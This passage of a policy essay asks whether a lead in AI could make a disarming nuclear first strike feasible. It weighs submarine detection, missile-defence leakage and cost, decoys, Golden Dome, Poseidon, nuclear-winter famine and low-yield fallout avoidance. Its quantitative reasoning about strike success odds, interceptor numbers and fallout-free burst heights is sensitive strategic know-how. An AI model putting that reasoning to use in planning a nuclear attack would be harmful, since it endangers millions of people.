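| A network able to find submarines | Attacker | Two to four years |
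| Defences against a weakened retaliation | Attacker | Three to five years |
| New missile submarines | Defender | Five to seven years |

AI now often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is close to what Pimpale expected of the early 2030s. That could bring his date forward, but AI cannot shorten every step equally, because someone still has to build the satellites, launch them and test them against real submarines. Pimpale names mass production as the largest technical uncertainty, since much of what factory workers know is not written down for AI to learn.

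Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay and in the 80,000 Hours interview that a disarming strike would need several difficult breakthroughs to work at the same moment, while a defender could spoil the attack by keeping just one part of its force hidden. Many of the defender's best measures, such as nets and faster trucks, do not require advanced AI. Armed forces also take much longer to adopt a new technology than engineers take to invent it. All this makes it easier for a country behind in AI to keep its deterrent.

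They accept that this could fail if AI advanced very quickly. Winter-Levy said the central question is whether the leader can turn AI progress into a military advantage faster than the threatened country can adapt. He cited Long and Green's view that, for parts of the 1960s to 1980s, the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter and change how it used them. A similar delay, combined with a much larger technical lead, might give a rival a brief opportunity to strike.

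Whether the defender responds in time depends partly on whether it notices the attacker's preparations. Pimpale suggests hiding some of them, for instance by adding radar to communications satellites. But he also considers missile defence essential to the plan, and he admits that nobody could disguise large fields of interceptors or a huge constellation of them in space. This is a serious problem for his argument, because building the defences gives the rival years of warning, and leaving them out to preserve surprise means the attacker has to find almost every submarine. He answers that the side with better AI could overcome each countermeasure faster than the other side could invent the next. That is plausible for software and sensors, but less so when the defender can put up a net in a few weeks and the attacker needs a new set of satellites to overcome it.

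Edward Geist, the RAND researcher whom Fearon cited on deception, doubts that a large lead in AI would be enough to find nearly every weapon, because armies can also use AI to plan better deceptions. He thinks the search may be too hard for any computer, and part of the difficulty is matching reports from different sensors. If two sensors each report ten trucks, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair the reports. If a third sensor also reports ten, there are about 13 trillion ways to match them. Computer scientists have fast methods for matching two lists, but they do not expect to find a fast method that always gives the best match for three or more.

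Tracking programs often do well with approximations, however, so a computer does not always need the best possible match. Winter-Levy said he did not know whether he would go as far as Geist. The argument about deception is stronger when it does not depend on computing power. If a decoy looks exactly like a launcher to every sensor the attacker has, no AI could use the data to tell them apart. With nine perfect decoys for each of its 132 launchers, China would present 1,320 targets. Even if the attacker knew exactly where every vehicle was, aiming one warhead at each would use three-quarters of the deployed American force.

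Perfect decoys are hard to make. Each would need the weight, heat and radio traffic of a real launcher, and probably its own guards and fuel tanker. The resemblance would have to hold for years while the attacker looked for differences. Pimpale points out that crewing all those vehicles would be a heavy burden. AI might detect a small habit that distinguishes real convoys from false ones, and the defender might never find out. Geist is probably right that deception will leave the attacker with some doubt, but how much will depend on how carefully each country deceives.

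Whichever of these authors is right about the 2030s, China or Russia could protect its weapons most quickly by leaving its peacetime posture. It could send more submarines to sea and disperse its launchers long before it could build new ones, and neither step requires good AI. This would remove much of the advantage that Lieber and Press assumed for the attacker in 2006 and that Pimpale still relies on. The hardest threat to counter would be one the defender could not see. If AI became able to locate launchers or submarines from data that the United States or China already collects, the rival would have no new satellites or sensors to notice.

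A country that suspects a rival could use AI to find and destroy nearly all its nuclear weapons may take precautions without knowing whether it needs them. Winter-Levy worries about launch crews driving faster, submarines communicating less often and junior officers gaining the authority to fire. Each of these would make a disarming strike less likely to succeed but would also raise the risk of an accidental nuclear war.

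## What missile defence would have to stop

A missile defence that could not stop China's or Russia's whole arsenal might still stop the missiles that survived a first strike. The United States has 44 interceptors to protect its territory from long-range missiles. China could exhaust them with less than a tenth of its roughly 600 warheads, but if only six warheads survived, the United States would have seven interceptors for each. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) notes that American interceptors, including those on ships, could far outnumber the Chinese missiles likely to survive an American first strike.

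Retaliation after a first strike would also be less organised than a planned attack. A country that attacks first can blind satellites, destroy radars and launch hundreds of missiles together. Surviving crews may be out of contact with each other, and Pimpale points out that few would have weapons that can reach satellites. The attacker also chooses the date, so it can prepare its defences. For example, one of the two American radars meant to distinguish warheads from decoys sits on a floating platform and is useful only if it is already in the right place. A surviving submarine would be harder to deal with, because its crew could still fire ten or more missiles in quick succession.

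### Combining the strike and the defence

Suppose a rival has 600 warheads, and every one that survives the first strike is launched and works. The attacker wants a 95 percent chance that none arrives. By the same calculation as before, if *n* warheads survive, the defence's chance of stopping each one has to be the *n*th root of 0.95.

A defender can raise that chance by firing several interceptors at each warhead. American interceptors have hit their targets in 55 percent of tests. If each shot has a 55 percent chance of success and the shots fail independently, *m* shots stop a warhead with probability:

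*1 − 0.45^m*

| Share destroyed by the first strike | Warheads left | Chance of stopping each one | Shots at each | Interceptors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 | 99.99% | 12 | 7,200 |
| 90% | 60 | 99.9% | 9 | 540 |
| 95% | 30 | 99.8% | 8 | 240 |
| 99% | 6 | 99.1% | 6 | 36 |

A more effective first strike hardly changes how reliable the attacker's missile defence has to be, but it greatly reduces the number of interceptors needed. Even if six warheads survive, the defence must have a more than 99% chance of stopping each one. That would take 36 interceptors, compared with 7,200 for the full arsenal.

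The attacker needs far fewer interceptors if its leader would accept some damage. If the leader would accept five explosions, 240 interceptors would be enough against 60 surviving warheads. Against six warheads, four interceptors would be enough, because only one of the four has to hit.

### The existing American system

The 44 interceptors belong to the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, which has 40 in Alaska and four in California. Each releases a "kill vehicle" that steers into the path of a warhead in space and destroys it by collision. The American Physical Society counts 11 hits in 20 tests since 1999.

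Taken at face value, this record suggests that the system could already stop six warheads. Military planners expect to fire four or five interceptors at each object. Four per warhead would give a 78 percent chance of stopping all six, and five would give 89 percent. If the United States fired all 44 interceptors, the chance would be 98 percent. But if it fired all 44 at the 40 warheads on a British submarine, about 17 would get through on average, and about 36 out of 60 would.

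The 98 percent figure is far too optimistic. Twenty tests are so few that the real success rate could plausibly be as low as 32 percent, which would cut the chance of stopping all six to about 69 percent. The tests were also easy. Only two used a target with the range of an intercontinental missile, and in every successful test the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. The system has fired more than one interceptor at a target only once, when it fired two, and has never engaged several missiles at once.

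Common-cause failure also limits how much extra shots can help. If there is a 10 percent chance that all the kill vehicles share a design flaw or cannot recognise the warhead, the chance of stopping all six is at most 90 percent, however many interceptors the United States buys.

Israel's Iron Dome and recent defences against Iranian missiles are poor evidence that a national defence would work, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* points out. Iron Dome reportedly disables 80 to 90 percent of short-range rockets. Letting one rocket in ten through may be tolerable when it carries ordinary explosives, but even if a national defence could match the 90 percent figure, it would stop all six nuclear warheads only 53 percent of the time.

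### How decoys increase leakage

How many warheads get through depends heavily on whether the defence can tell a warhead from a decoy. Space has no air to slow light objects down, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a warhead weighing hundreds of times as much. A missile can release many balloons and hide the warhead inside one of them. The objects appear only as points of light to a kill vehicle's infrared sensor until a few seconds before impact.

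If each of the six warheads had one perfect decoy, the 44 interceptors would have 12 objects to hit, and the chance of stopping every warhead would fall from 98 to about 70 percent. With nine decoys per warhead, there would be 60 objects, more than there are interceptors. The chance of stopping all six warheads would then be about 0.4 percent, and on average three or four warheads would get through.

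As of 2021, no test of the system had included complex countermeasures. When testers used decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor with the difference beforehand. The Pentagon's testing office still says the full system can stop a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The American Physical Society agrees that it may have some ability to do this, but expects it to remain unreliable against anything more for the next 15 years. The society's study considered only North Korea, not Russia or China, which have worked on countermeasures for decades.

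AI could help tell warheads from decoy balloons by combining radar and infrared data faster and noticing small differences in how objects move. It would fail if the balloons looked and moved exactly like warheads, just as it would fail to find real launchers among perfect decoys. Pimpale suggests hitting each object with a laser pulse, which would push a light balloon slightly off course but hardly move a heavy warhead. Interceptors could then ignore the balloons. American researchers studied this idea in the 1980s. It is more plausible than destroying warheads with lasers because it takes much less energy, but nobody has built such a system.

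A surviving missile could also make the missiles behind it harder for radar to track. A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of electrically charged gas, more than 400 kilometres across, that radars would have difficulty seeing through. A retaliating country might therefore gain more by exploding its first warhead in space than by aiming it at a city.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger defence, now called Golden Dome, against missiles from any country, including Russia and China. The order called for interceptors in space that would hit missiles in the boost phase, the few minutes after launch when their engines are still burning. A hit at that stage would destroy every warhead on board and avoid most of the trouble with decoys, which the missile would not yet have released.

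The programme's first goal is more modest. General Michael Guetlein, who runs it, said in September 2026 that the priority was to stop an attack by a "rogue" state or a surprise strike on the country's leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage mostly connects existing systems. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants this stage working by summer 2028 and the whole system finished in 2035. Officials said the command system had passed several tests, but they have released few details.

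The space-based interceptors are at an earlier stage. By August 2026, 12 contractors had passed ground tests in a prize competition. Flight tests should begin in 2027, and the Pentagon will order a full constellation only if Guetlein's office judges it feasible. Defense Daily's *Boost-Phase Missile Defense From Space Almost Impossible, Former Trump Officials Say* quotes doubts from two former officials, including Michael Griffin, who once ran Pentagon research. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has published the opposite view, that a layered defence with interceptors in space is achievable today. Nobody has yet shown that such a system can stop an intercontinental missile.

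Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system able to do what Trump's order described would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein's figure is probably lower partly because it covers a smaller system and a shorter period. He says outside estimates misunderstand his design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on it. In November, Senate appropriators complained about the difference and called for an independent estimate. They also objected to the Pentagon's plan to pay for most of the programme through one-off spending bills. Congress has already provided nearly $25 billion, but Guetlein warned in August that disagreement over future funding could end the programme.

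### Why the interceptors have to be so numerous

Interceptors in low orbit cannot stay above one country, because they circle the Earth while it turns beneath them. At any moment, most are too far from a given launch site to stop a missile. The American Physical Society calculated that an interceptor has to be within about 1,000 kilometres of a slow-burning missile to reach it in time. A circle with that radius covers about 0.6 percent of the Earth's surface.

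Missiles with shorter burn times make the problem much worse. North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for about 289 seconds, while its solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns for about 170. After the defence detects the launch and works out the missile's path, an interceptor has roughly half as long to reach the Hwasong-18 as it would to reach the Hwasong-15. It can therefore cover about half the distance and a quarter of the area, so the defence needs four times as many interceptors.

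| North Korean missiles launched together | Time to decide | Interceptors against Hwasong-15 | Interceptors against Hwasong-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 400 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 30 seconds | 500 | 3,600 |
| 10 | None | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 10 | 30 seconds | 5,500 | 36,000 |

These figures assume that every interceptor works and that Alaska and some northern American cities are left unprotected. The CBO's own design uses 7,800 satellites to engage ten missiles launched at nearly the same time, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*.

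An attacker that had struck first would be expecting retaliation, so unlike an ordinary defender, it could let its interceptors fire automatically and save the 30 seconds. Against the faster missile, this would cut the number of interceptors needed by more than half.

### The cost of one more missile

The cost-exchange ratio compares what one side spends on an extra weapon with what the other side must spend to counter it. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the missile builder can bankrupt the defence. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while a missile still cost $1 million, the defence would have the advantage.

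The actual cost ratio is far worse for the defence when interceptors are based in space. The American Physical Society estimates that one more intercontinental missile costs about $20 million, and that adding it to a salvo could force the defence to spend about 1,000 times as much. Countering it takes another full set of satellites, because most of them will be over the wrong part of the Earth at launch.

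Pimpale believes AI could make even this affordable. He assumes that covering one launch might take 10,000 interceptors, so stopping ten missiles from a single submarine would take 100,000. Each would weigh about a tonne, so launching them all on reusable rockets at $100 a kilogram would cost $10 billion. He guesses that AI and mass production could cut the cost of making each interceptor to about $100,000, adding another $10 billion. The $20 billion total is less than 2.5% of the annual American defence budget, which is more than $800 billion.

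The number of interceptors is about right for one submarine. Pimpale says a submarine can fire about one missile a minute, and satellite movement refills a gap in coverage in about 200 seconds, so a constellation would have to deal with only three or four missiles at once. But in 1991 a Soviet submarine launched all 16 of its missiles in under four minutes. If each interceptor had a 90 percent chance of success, the attacker would need three per missile to be 95 percent confident of stopping all 16. By the American Physical Society's figures for the Hwasong-18, that would take a constellation of about 77,000 interceptors if they fired automatically, or 173,000 if the attacker had 30 seconds to decide. Covering Arctic waters would take more.

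Pimpale's price of $200,000 per interceptor is much harder to believe, because it is about a hundredth of what other estimates imply. The CBO puts the cost of the space layer at about $743 billion, according to ISS Tracker's *Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion price tag for Golden Dome*, and the satellites need replacing about every five years. Over 20 years, that works out at roughly $24 million per satellite. The American Physical Society's older estimate implies $20 million to $32 million per interceptor, including launch.

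A middle estimate comes from the planned cost of SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which the American Physical Society puts at about $3 million per tonne, including launch. At that price, Pimpale's constellation would cost $300 billion, or about $60 billion a year if the satellites last five years, which a superpower could still afford. But an interceptor needs powerful engines and precise sensors that a communications satellite does not, and it has to work the first time. At the CBO's price, 100,000 interceptors would cost $2.4 trillion. Pimpale's conclusion that a superpower could afford the constellation therefore holds only if interceptors cost much less than the CBO's price, though they need not cost as little as he predicts.

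Cheaper interceptors alone would not reverse the cost-exchange ratio. Even at Pimpale's prices, the 10,000 interceptors needed to counter one more missile in a salvo would cost $2 billion, or 100 times as much as the missile. A first strike that destroyed 99 percent of missiles would equalise the costs, because the rival would have to buy 100 missiles, also for $2 billion, to expect one more to survive. At the American Physical Society's prices, the attacker would still have to spend at least five times as much as its rival, and it would also need weapons to destroy the other 99 missiles.

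Ground-based interceptors may be better value for the attacker. Today's cost about $70 million each, so six shots at one warhead cost $420 million. Pimpale expects AI to cut the price to about $3 million, and he would put dozens of small kill vehicles on each interceptor. Even with one kill vehicle per interceptor, six shots would then cost $18 million, slightly less than a new missile. Nine perfect decoys would raise the cost to $180 million. Unless the attacker can identify decoys, balloons could make the defence too expensive even with very cheap interceptors.

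### How the rival could respond

The simplest response to missile defence is to build more warheads. The Soviet Union expanded its arsenal partly because of American missile defences, and China may be doing the same. Pimpale accepts that this would work in the short term but expects the country with better AI to win a long arms race. A rival can get more from its spending by putting the new missiles where they are likely to survive together. A space-based defence can stop missiles fired one at a time from scattered trucks relatively easily, because different interceptors are overhead at each place. Missiles fired together by submarines in one area are much harder to stop, although Pimpale notes that gathering the submarines there would also make them easier to find.

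A rival could also build faster-burning missiles. In the North Korean example, switching from liquid to solid fuel quadruples the number of interceptors needed without adding any warheads. Soviet designers worked on missiles that would burn out while still in the atmosphere, where many space-based interceptors could not reach them.

Manoeuvring glide vehicles are better at avoiding ground-based interceptors. They separate from their rockets early and fly through the upper atmosphere on paths that existing ground radars cannot track until late. They are also heavy. Russia's Sarmat missile can carry 16 ordinary warheads or only three Avangard gliders, so a rival that uses gliders gives up much of its firepower. Interceptors in space could still hit the rocket before the glider separates. Pimpale guesses that a future submarine might carry three to five gliders and thinks that defences around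 major cities could handle them. He may be right, but the rival could aim at a city with no defences, so the attacker would have to defend every city it was unwilling to lose. Three gliders would be unlikely to destroy a country, but they could be enough to deter a leader who would not risk losing one city.

Satellites are vulnerable to attack because their orbits are predictable. The rival would only have to destroy enough of the 100,000 to open a gap overhead for a few minutes. Pimpale argues in response that few anti-satellite weapons would survive a first strike. This is a reasonable argument about retaliation, but the rival could act sooner. The American Physical Society suggests that it might attack or sabotage the first interceptors as they reach orbit, before there are enough to protect anyone. That would be an act of war, but a country that expects to lose its deterrent might take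 the risk.

In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) argue that Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures, and they call space-based interceptors "expensive yet brittle". This is a persuasive objection to relying on space-based interceptors against an intact arsenal, but it is weaker when a defence has to stop only the few missiles that survive a first strike, because many of the countermeasures would have to survive the strike too.

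### Weapons that avoid missile defences

A rival could instead retaliate with weapons that interceptors cannot hit. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone about 24 metres long, to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean and explode it near a coastal city. A special submarine can launch it, or it could wait on the seabed. Russia claims Poseidon can travel at up to 100 knots, but outsiders have verified little about the drone.

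Pimpale considers Poseidon the least credible threat to an attacker. It can strike only coasts, and he thinks a country could protect its main ports with active sonar and torpedoes. Even at 100 knots, Poseidon would take almost two days to travel 8,000 kilometres, so the attacker would have time to search for it. He also argues that anyone able to find missile submarines could find Poseidon and its launchers.

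That last argument is doubtful for a drone already lying on the seabed. It is much smaller than a submarine, leaves no wake, and could still be used if its launch submarine were destroyed. Stopping it near the coast could also be difficult. If sonar detected it 50 kilometres away moving at 100 knots, it would arrive in about 16 minutes. Most torpedoes are much slower, so they would have to meet it head-on. Poseidon is unproven, as Pimpale says, but an attacker who cannot accept losing a coastal city would need better evidence that it would fail.

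Weapons that don't travel underwater could also get around defences against long-range missiles. The American Physical Society mentions cruise missiles and short-range missiles fired from ships near the American coast. Russia is also developing Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could in theory fly almost any distance and approach from an unexpected direction. Ordinary air defences can shoot down slow cruise missiles, but they would have to be near the target, and few American cities have them.

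Smuggling a bomb into the attacker's country would avoid every interceptor, but it would be difficult after a first strike because the attacker would close its borders and search ships and trucks. A bomb hidden there beforehand would already be past the border, but the people guarding it could lose it, defect or set it off without permission. If the other country discovered it in peacetime, it might start the war the bomb was meant to prevent. A bomb kept secret could not deter an attack, as with Perimeter, while announcing it would start a search. No state is known to have hidden a nuclear weapon in a rival's country.

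A rival might also threaten to explode "salted" bombs, designed to produce as much long-lasting fallout as possible, on its own territory. The wind would carry some of the fallout to the attacker. Pimpale thinks this could kill from tens of thousands to millions of people in the attacking country, depending on the number of bombs and how well people sheltered. But most of the fallout would land near the explosions and kill the rival's own citizens, so the threat might be hard to believe. The bombs would also have to survive the first strike.

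The possibility of such weapons may still deter an attacker, even if none is likely to work. A leader who needs a 92 percent chance of complete success would not attack if there were a ten percent chance that one underwater drone or hidden bomb would destroy a city, just as an undetected submarine ruled out an attack earlier. Even perfect missile defence would not help. The same weapon would make little difference to a leader who would accept ten explosions. A rival would need a dozen or more weapons that could survive a first strike and reach their targets to deter that leader, and these would be much harder to hide and control than one.

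## Costs of a first strike that need no retaliation

An attacker certain of facing no retaliation from its target could still lose by attacking. Smoke from the fires might ruin its own harvests, and other nuclear states could still strike it. In the decision rule, both harms raise S, the loss from a successful strike, which in turn raises the chance of success an attacker would need.

### Soot and harvests

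A nuclear explosion over a city can start fires across many square kilometres. If the fires are intense enough, they carry soot high into the atmosphere, where sunlight heats the dark particles and makes them rise further. Rain soon washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can block sunlight for years.

Scientists named this effect "nuclear winter" in the early 1980s. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes how the astrophysicist Carl Sagan applied it to a first strike. Sagan reasoned that firestorms in the enemy's cities could threaten the survival of the United States even if it won a nuclear war with little damage at home. Scientists who share this view call the result "self-assured destruction".

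In 2022, Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and her colleagues estimated the famine that soot from a nuclear war would cause. They simulated how different amounts of soot would change the climate, then used the results in models of crops and fisheries.

| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Warheads on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
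|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

An attacker would care most about famine in its own country, the severity of which depends heavily on latitude. With 27 million tonnes of soot, calories from crops and fish fall by 30 to 86 percent in the northern nuclear states, including the United States, Russia and China, but by less than ten percent in India, Pakistan and Israel. The United States could still feed itself after the smaller wars, but not the larger ones, if it gave people half the grain it now feeds to animals.

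The famine figures assume that all international trade in food stops. If countries instead shared food evenly, wasted none and stopped feeding crops to livestock, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. That much cooperation seems unlikely after a nuclear war, especially with the country that started it.

### How much soot would rise

Xia's team started with soot already in the stratosphere, and the main scientific dispute is about how much would get there. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts their estimates with those of Jon Reisner and colleagues, who expect fires to produce less soot and spread it less widely. Reisner works at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons. Critics reply that his team's main simulation had too little fuel in the target area and stopped too early to capture smoke that can take days to rise into the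 stratosphere.

Ross finds that university researchers have mostly predicted severe cooling, while scientists at weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. He suspects that the laboratories' interest in a first-strike capability has influenced their scientists' judgement. That possible bias is a reason to check their assumptions about how cities burn carefully, but it doesn't show that those assumptions are wrong.

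The latest American assessment, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), also leaves the question unresolved. Congress asked for the study, and the committee reviewed existing research without running its own models. It found that uncertainty accumulates at each step from explosion to famine, and is greatest for the fires and for how people would respond. The committee wants several research groups to run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists do for global warming. A United Nations panel is expected to publish its own study in 2027.

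One weakness in the case for severe cooling is the common assumption that every explosion over a city causes a firestorm, a fire so intense that it draws in air from all sides. The National Academies cite a firestorm threshold of about 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, while one survey found an average of only 14 to 21 in American cities. But the threshold comes from a few wartime fires, mainly Hiroshima, and some city centres hold far more fuel than average. Newer models also suggest that sunlight can lift smoke from weaker fires into the stratosphere. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose this way, but it carried at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, a 250th of the amount in Xia's smallest case.

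A leader does not need a settled answer to be cautious, because even a modest chance of losing several harvests adds a lot to the expected harm from attacking. But that risk can only deter a leader who knows about it. According to Ross, the US Defense Department has limited its assessments to immediate military effects, such as blast and local fallout. A president who relied on those assessments might never learn of the danger to American farms.

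### Why silo fields burn less than cities

The amount of soot a fire emits is a simple product:

*soot = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of fuel that burns × soot per kilogram burned*

Grassland holds about half a kilogram of fuel per square metre, and a fire burns roughly 80 percent of it. If half the fuel in an average American city burned, the city would burn 16 to 24 times as much fuel per square metre as grassland. Many American silos stand among grassland and farms, and China's newest silo fields are in desert, so a strike on them with hundreds of warheads could produce much less soot than the same number exploding over cities. But a temperate forest fire consumes about seven kilograms per square metre, as much as the city in this example, so attacks on forested launcher bases could burn a lot of fuel.

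A first strike would also have to hit targets near cities. In the National Academies scenario for a war between the United States and China, 180 of the 400 explosions are in or beside urban areas. That scenario includes both sides' attacks, so it is weak evidence of how many cities a purely disarming strike would burn. Attacks on bomber and submarine bases would be particularly dangerous for people in nearby cities. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, noted that an attack on the submarine base near Charleston, South Carolina, would put more than 200,000 people at immediate risk.

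*A National Pragmatic Safety Limit for Nuclear Weapon Quantities* (Pearce and Denkenberger, 2018) gives the best-known estimate of how many weapons a state could safely use. It tries to find the number beyond which an attacker would harm itself unacceptably even if nobody retaliated. Its assumptions favour the attacker: every weapon hits its target, no fallout harms the attacker's people, and the only harm to the attacker comes from the effect on climate and food. Pearce and Denkenberger applied these assumptions to the United States, which they considered the best placed of any nuclear state to cope because it is rich and has plenty of farmland.

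They compared attacks with 7,000, 1,000 and 100 weapons. Since an attacker would hit the most densely populated places first, they assumed that soot grows only with the square root of the number of weapons:

*soot from n weapons = soot from 7,000 weapons × √(n / 7,000)*

By this rule, 100 weapons produce 12 percent as much soot as 7,000, or about four million tonnes on average. Pearce and Denkenberger concluded that using more than 100 would do unacceptable damage to the attacker's own society. They also calculated that 100 weapons on Chinese cities would kill at least 34 million people, which they thought was enough to deter any rational leader. They mention that Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, proposed a stricter limit of 50 weapons worldwide, though Baum found that too few for deterrence.

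The limit of 100 warheads is a reasonable warning against attacking cities, but it does not apply to a disarming strike. Pearce and Denkenberger assumed that the attacker aimed to kill as many people as possible, while a planner trying to disarm China would aim mostly at silos. Even 1,700 warheads on desert silos might produce less soot than 100 on cities. Climate effects are therefore a much stronger deterrent to a war that spreads to cities than to a first strike that avoids them.

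### Deaths in the target country

Strikes on silos may start fewer fires but can cause far more fallout. To destroy a hardened target, attackers often explode a warhead on or near the ground, where the fireball sucks up soil and makes it radioactive. The congressional study, reproduced by Atomic Archive, summarises secret American calculations from the 1970s of how many people would die if each side attacked the other's silos.

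| Silos attacked | Warheads on each silo | Share of the population killed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | One of up to 1 megaton, in the air | Less than 1% |
| Soviet | One of 200 kilotons, on the ground | 1% |
| Soviet | One of 1 megaton, on the ground | 4% |
| American | Two of 550 kilotons, in the air | 1% |
| American | One of 550 kilotons in the air, one on the ground | 3% |
| American | Two of 3 megatons, on the ground | 10% |

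Ten percent of Americans was then about 22 million people, and four percent of the Soviet population was about ten million. An attack on nuclear forces and other military targets, including leadership centres, would have killed far more, between 15 and 24 percent of the Soviet population. Deaths also depended on shelter. For an attack on all American nuclear forces, they ranged from under one percent of the population if everyone had good fallout protection to 11 percent if people had almost none.

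These figures are only a rough guide to an attack on China today. China has about a quarter as many silos as the Soviet Union had in the early 1980s, but sending five warheads to each Chinese silo would cause more explosions than sending one to each Soviet silo.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that accurate low-yield weapons could cut such deaths by orders of magnitude. In an earlier essay, they said that some targeting strategies would now create virtually no fallout. The physics supports them, at least for targets whose location is known. The distance at which a blast can destroy a given target grows with the cube root of the yield, so a missile that lands ten times closer can destroy the same target with a thousandth of the explosive power. A warhead of about half a kiloton could then replace one of 475 kilotons.

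The smaller warhead also makes it easier to avoid fallout. The National Academies give a formula for the lowest height at which an explosion causes little early fallout:

*height in feet = 180 × (yield in kilotons)^0.4*

The lowest height at which a warhead can explode without making much fallout is about 650 metres for 475 kilotons and about 40 metres for half a kiloton. At 650 metres, the larger warhead may be too high to destroy a strong silo. Cutting the yield a thousandfold reduces this safe height sixteenfold but the lethal distance only tenfold, so a smaller warhead can avoid making much fallout while exploding closer to the silo, relative to its lethal distance.

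Pimpale estimates that very small warheads might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands, and thinks this would make leaders more willing to consider a first strike. That is probably true of a leader who shared Truman's moral objections to the bomb, and Carl Kaysen's smaller raid had a similar appeal in 1961. Fewer deaths would also weaken a legal objection. The United States and Britain have said they would follow the law of armed conflict in any nuclear operation, and an attack that killed ten million civilians would be very hard to reconcile with it.

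This restraint may never have been very strong. In the survey about North Korea, the expected number of deaths hardly affected Americans' support for a nuclear strike. Reducing that number may therefore not change voters' minds much, though officials who had to give the order might feel differently.

Low-yield weapons remove much of the moral objection to attacking silos, but using them against mobile launchers requires much better intelligence. In the earlier example, 25 warheads could cover the area a mobile launcher might reach in half an hour. With a thousandth of the yield, each warhead would cover a hundredth of the area, and the attacker would need 2,500. A leader who wants to spare civilians must therefore either know almost exactly where each launcher is or accept a greater risk that some survive.

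### The other nuclear states

An attacker that disarmed one rival would have fewer warheads left to deter the others. If the United States sent five warheads to each Chinese silo, it would have only about 70 deployed warheads left to deter Russia, which has almost 1,800. About 1,900 more would be in storage, but crews would need time to load them. Sending only two warheads to each silo would leave about 1,100 deployed, but more silos would survive.

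Russia would not necessarily attack, because the remaining 70 American warheads, if they were on submarines, could still threaten more than a quarter of its population by McKinzie and colleagues' count. But the United States would have lost most of its ability to limit the damage from a war with Russia, just after giving Russian leaders good reason to fear that they were next. Those leaders would probably put their forces on alert and might delegate authority to launch. American land-based missiles on their way to China would also cross Russian territory, and Russian officers would have only minutes to decide where the missiles were going.

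Attacking Russia and China together would avoid leaving one of them free to respond, but both attacks would have to succeed. If the results were independent, each attack would need about a 96 percent chance of success to give a 92 percent chance of both succeeding. The United States also has too few deployed warheads even for the attack on Russia alone that Lieber and Press modelled in 2006.

China would have a similar problem if it attacked the United States, because Britain and France are American allies with their own submarines. NATO's treaty treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. Pimpale finds it extremely unclear whether Britain and France would retaliate on America's behalf, and their leaders would have good reason to hesitate while their own cities were intact. But China could not count on them to hesitate. If it added one British and one French submarine to its targets,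 and had a five percent chance of missing each, its chance of complete success would be at most about 90 percent, even if it was certain to destroy every American weapon.

A very large lead in AI might frighten the remaining states into submission. Pimpale suggests that a country able to disarm its rivals could say so openly and win without fighting. But the announcement would also give every other nuclear state a reason to hide its weapons, and might persuade countries without nuclear weapons to build some.

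### The norm against nuclear use

The Carnegie Endowment's *Toward Accountable Nuclear Deterrents* (2020) notes that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. An attacker would break this norm of non-use on a huge scale, probably against a country that had not attacked it. Its allies might close their bases or leave the alliance, and its trading partners might impose sanctions. Other nuclear states might also feel freer to use their own weapons.

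Third countries would have a direct grievance if the war harmed their food supply. More than half the world's states have backed a treaty banning nuclear weapons, partly because they fear what nuclear war would do to the climate. Third countries' anger would matter less to an attacker that expected to dominate the world afterwards, but even a dominant state needs imports, and it needs officials who will carry out its orders.

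How much the norm against using nuclear weapons restrains leaders by itself is hard to judge, because they have usually had other reasons not to attack. The norm would also be weaker against an attack that used few nuclear weapons. Ukraine's drones damaged Russian nuclear bombers with conventional explosives, and cyber attacks on command networks need no explosives. A mostly conventional first strike could avoid some of the condemnation, though hardened silos would be difficult to destroy with conventional weapons.

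### What AI could change

AI could do most to reduce deaths in the target country. Better guidance would allow smaller warheads, and better tracking would let an attacker use them against mobile launchers. Smaller explosions would also ignite less material and produce less soot. Faster retargeting would let the attacker use fewer warheads on silos and keep more in reserve against other nuclear states.

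AI might also help an attacker survive a nuclear winter. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* argues that the long-term toll will depend crucially on how food systems adapt, including by producing foods that could replace failed crops. AI could help develop these foods and plan rationing. But the attacker would still have to build factories and fill warehouses to get through years without harvests, and a rival might notice these preparations.

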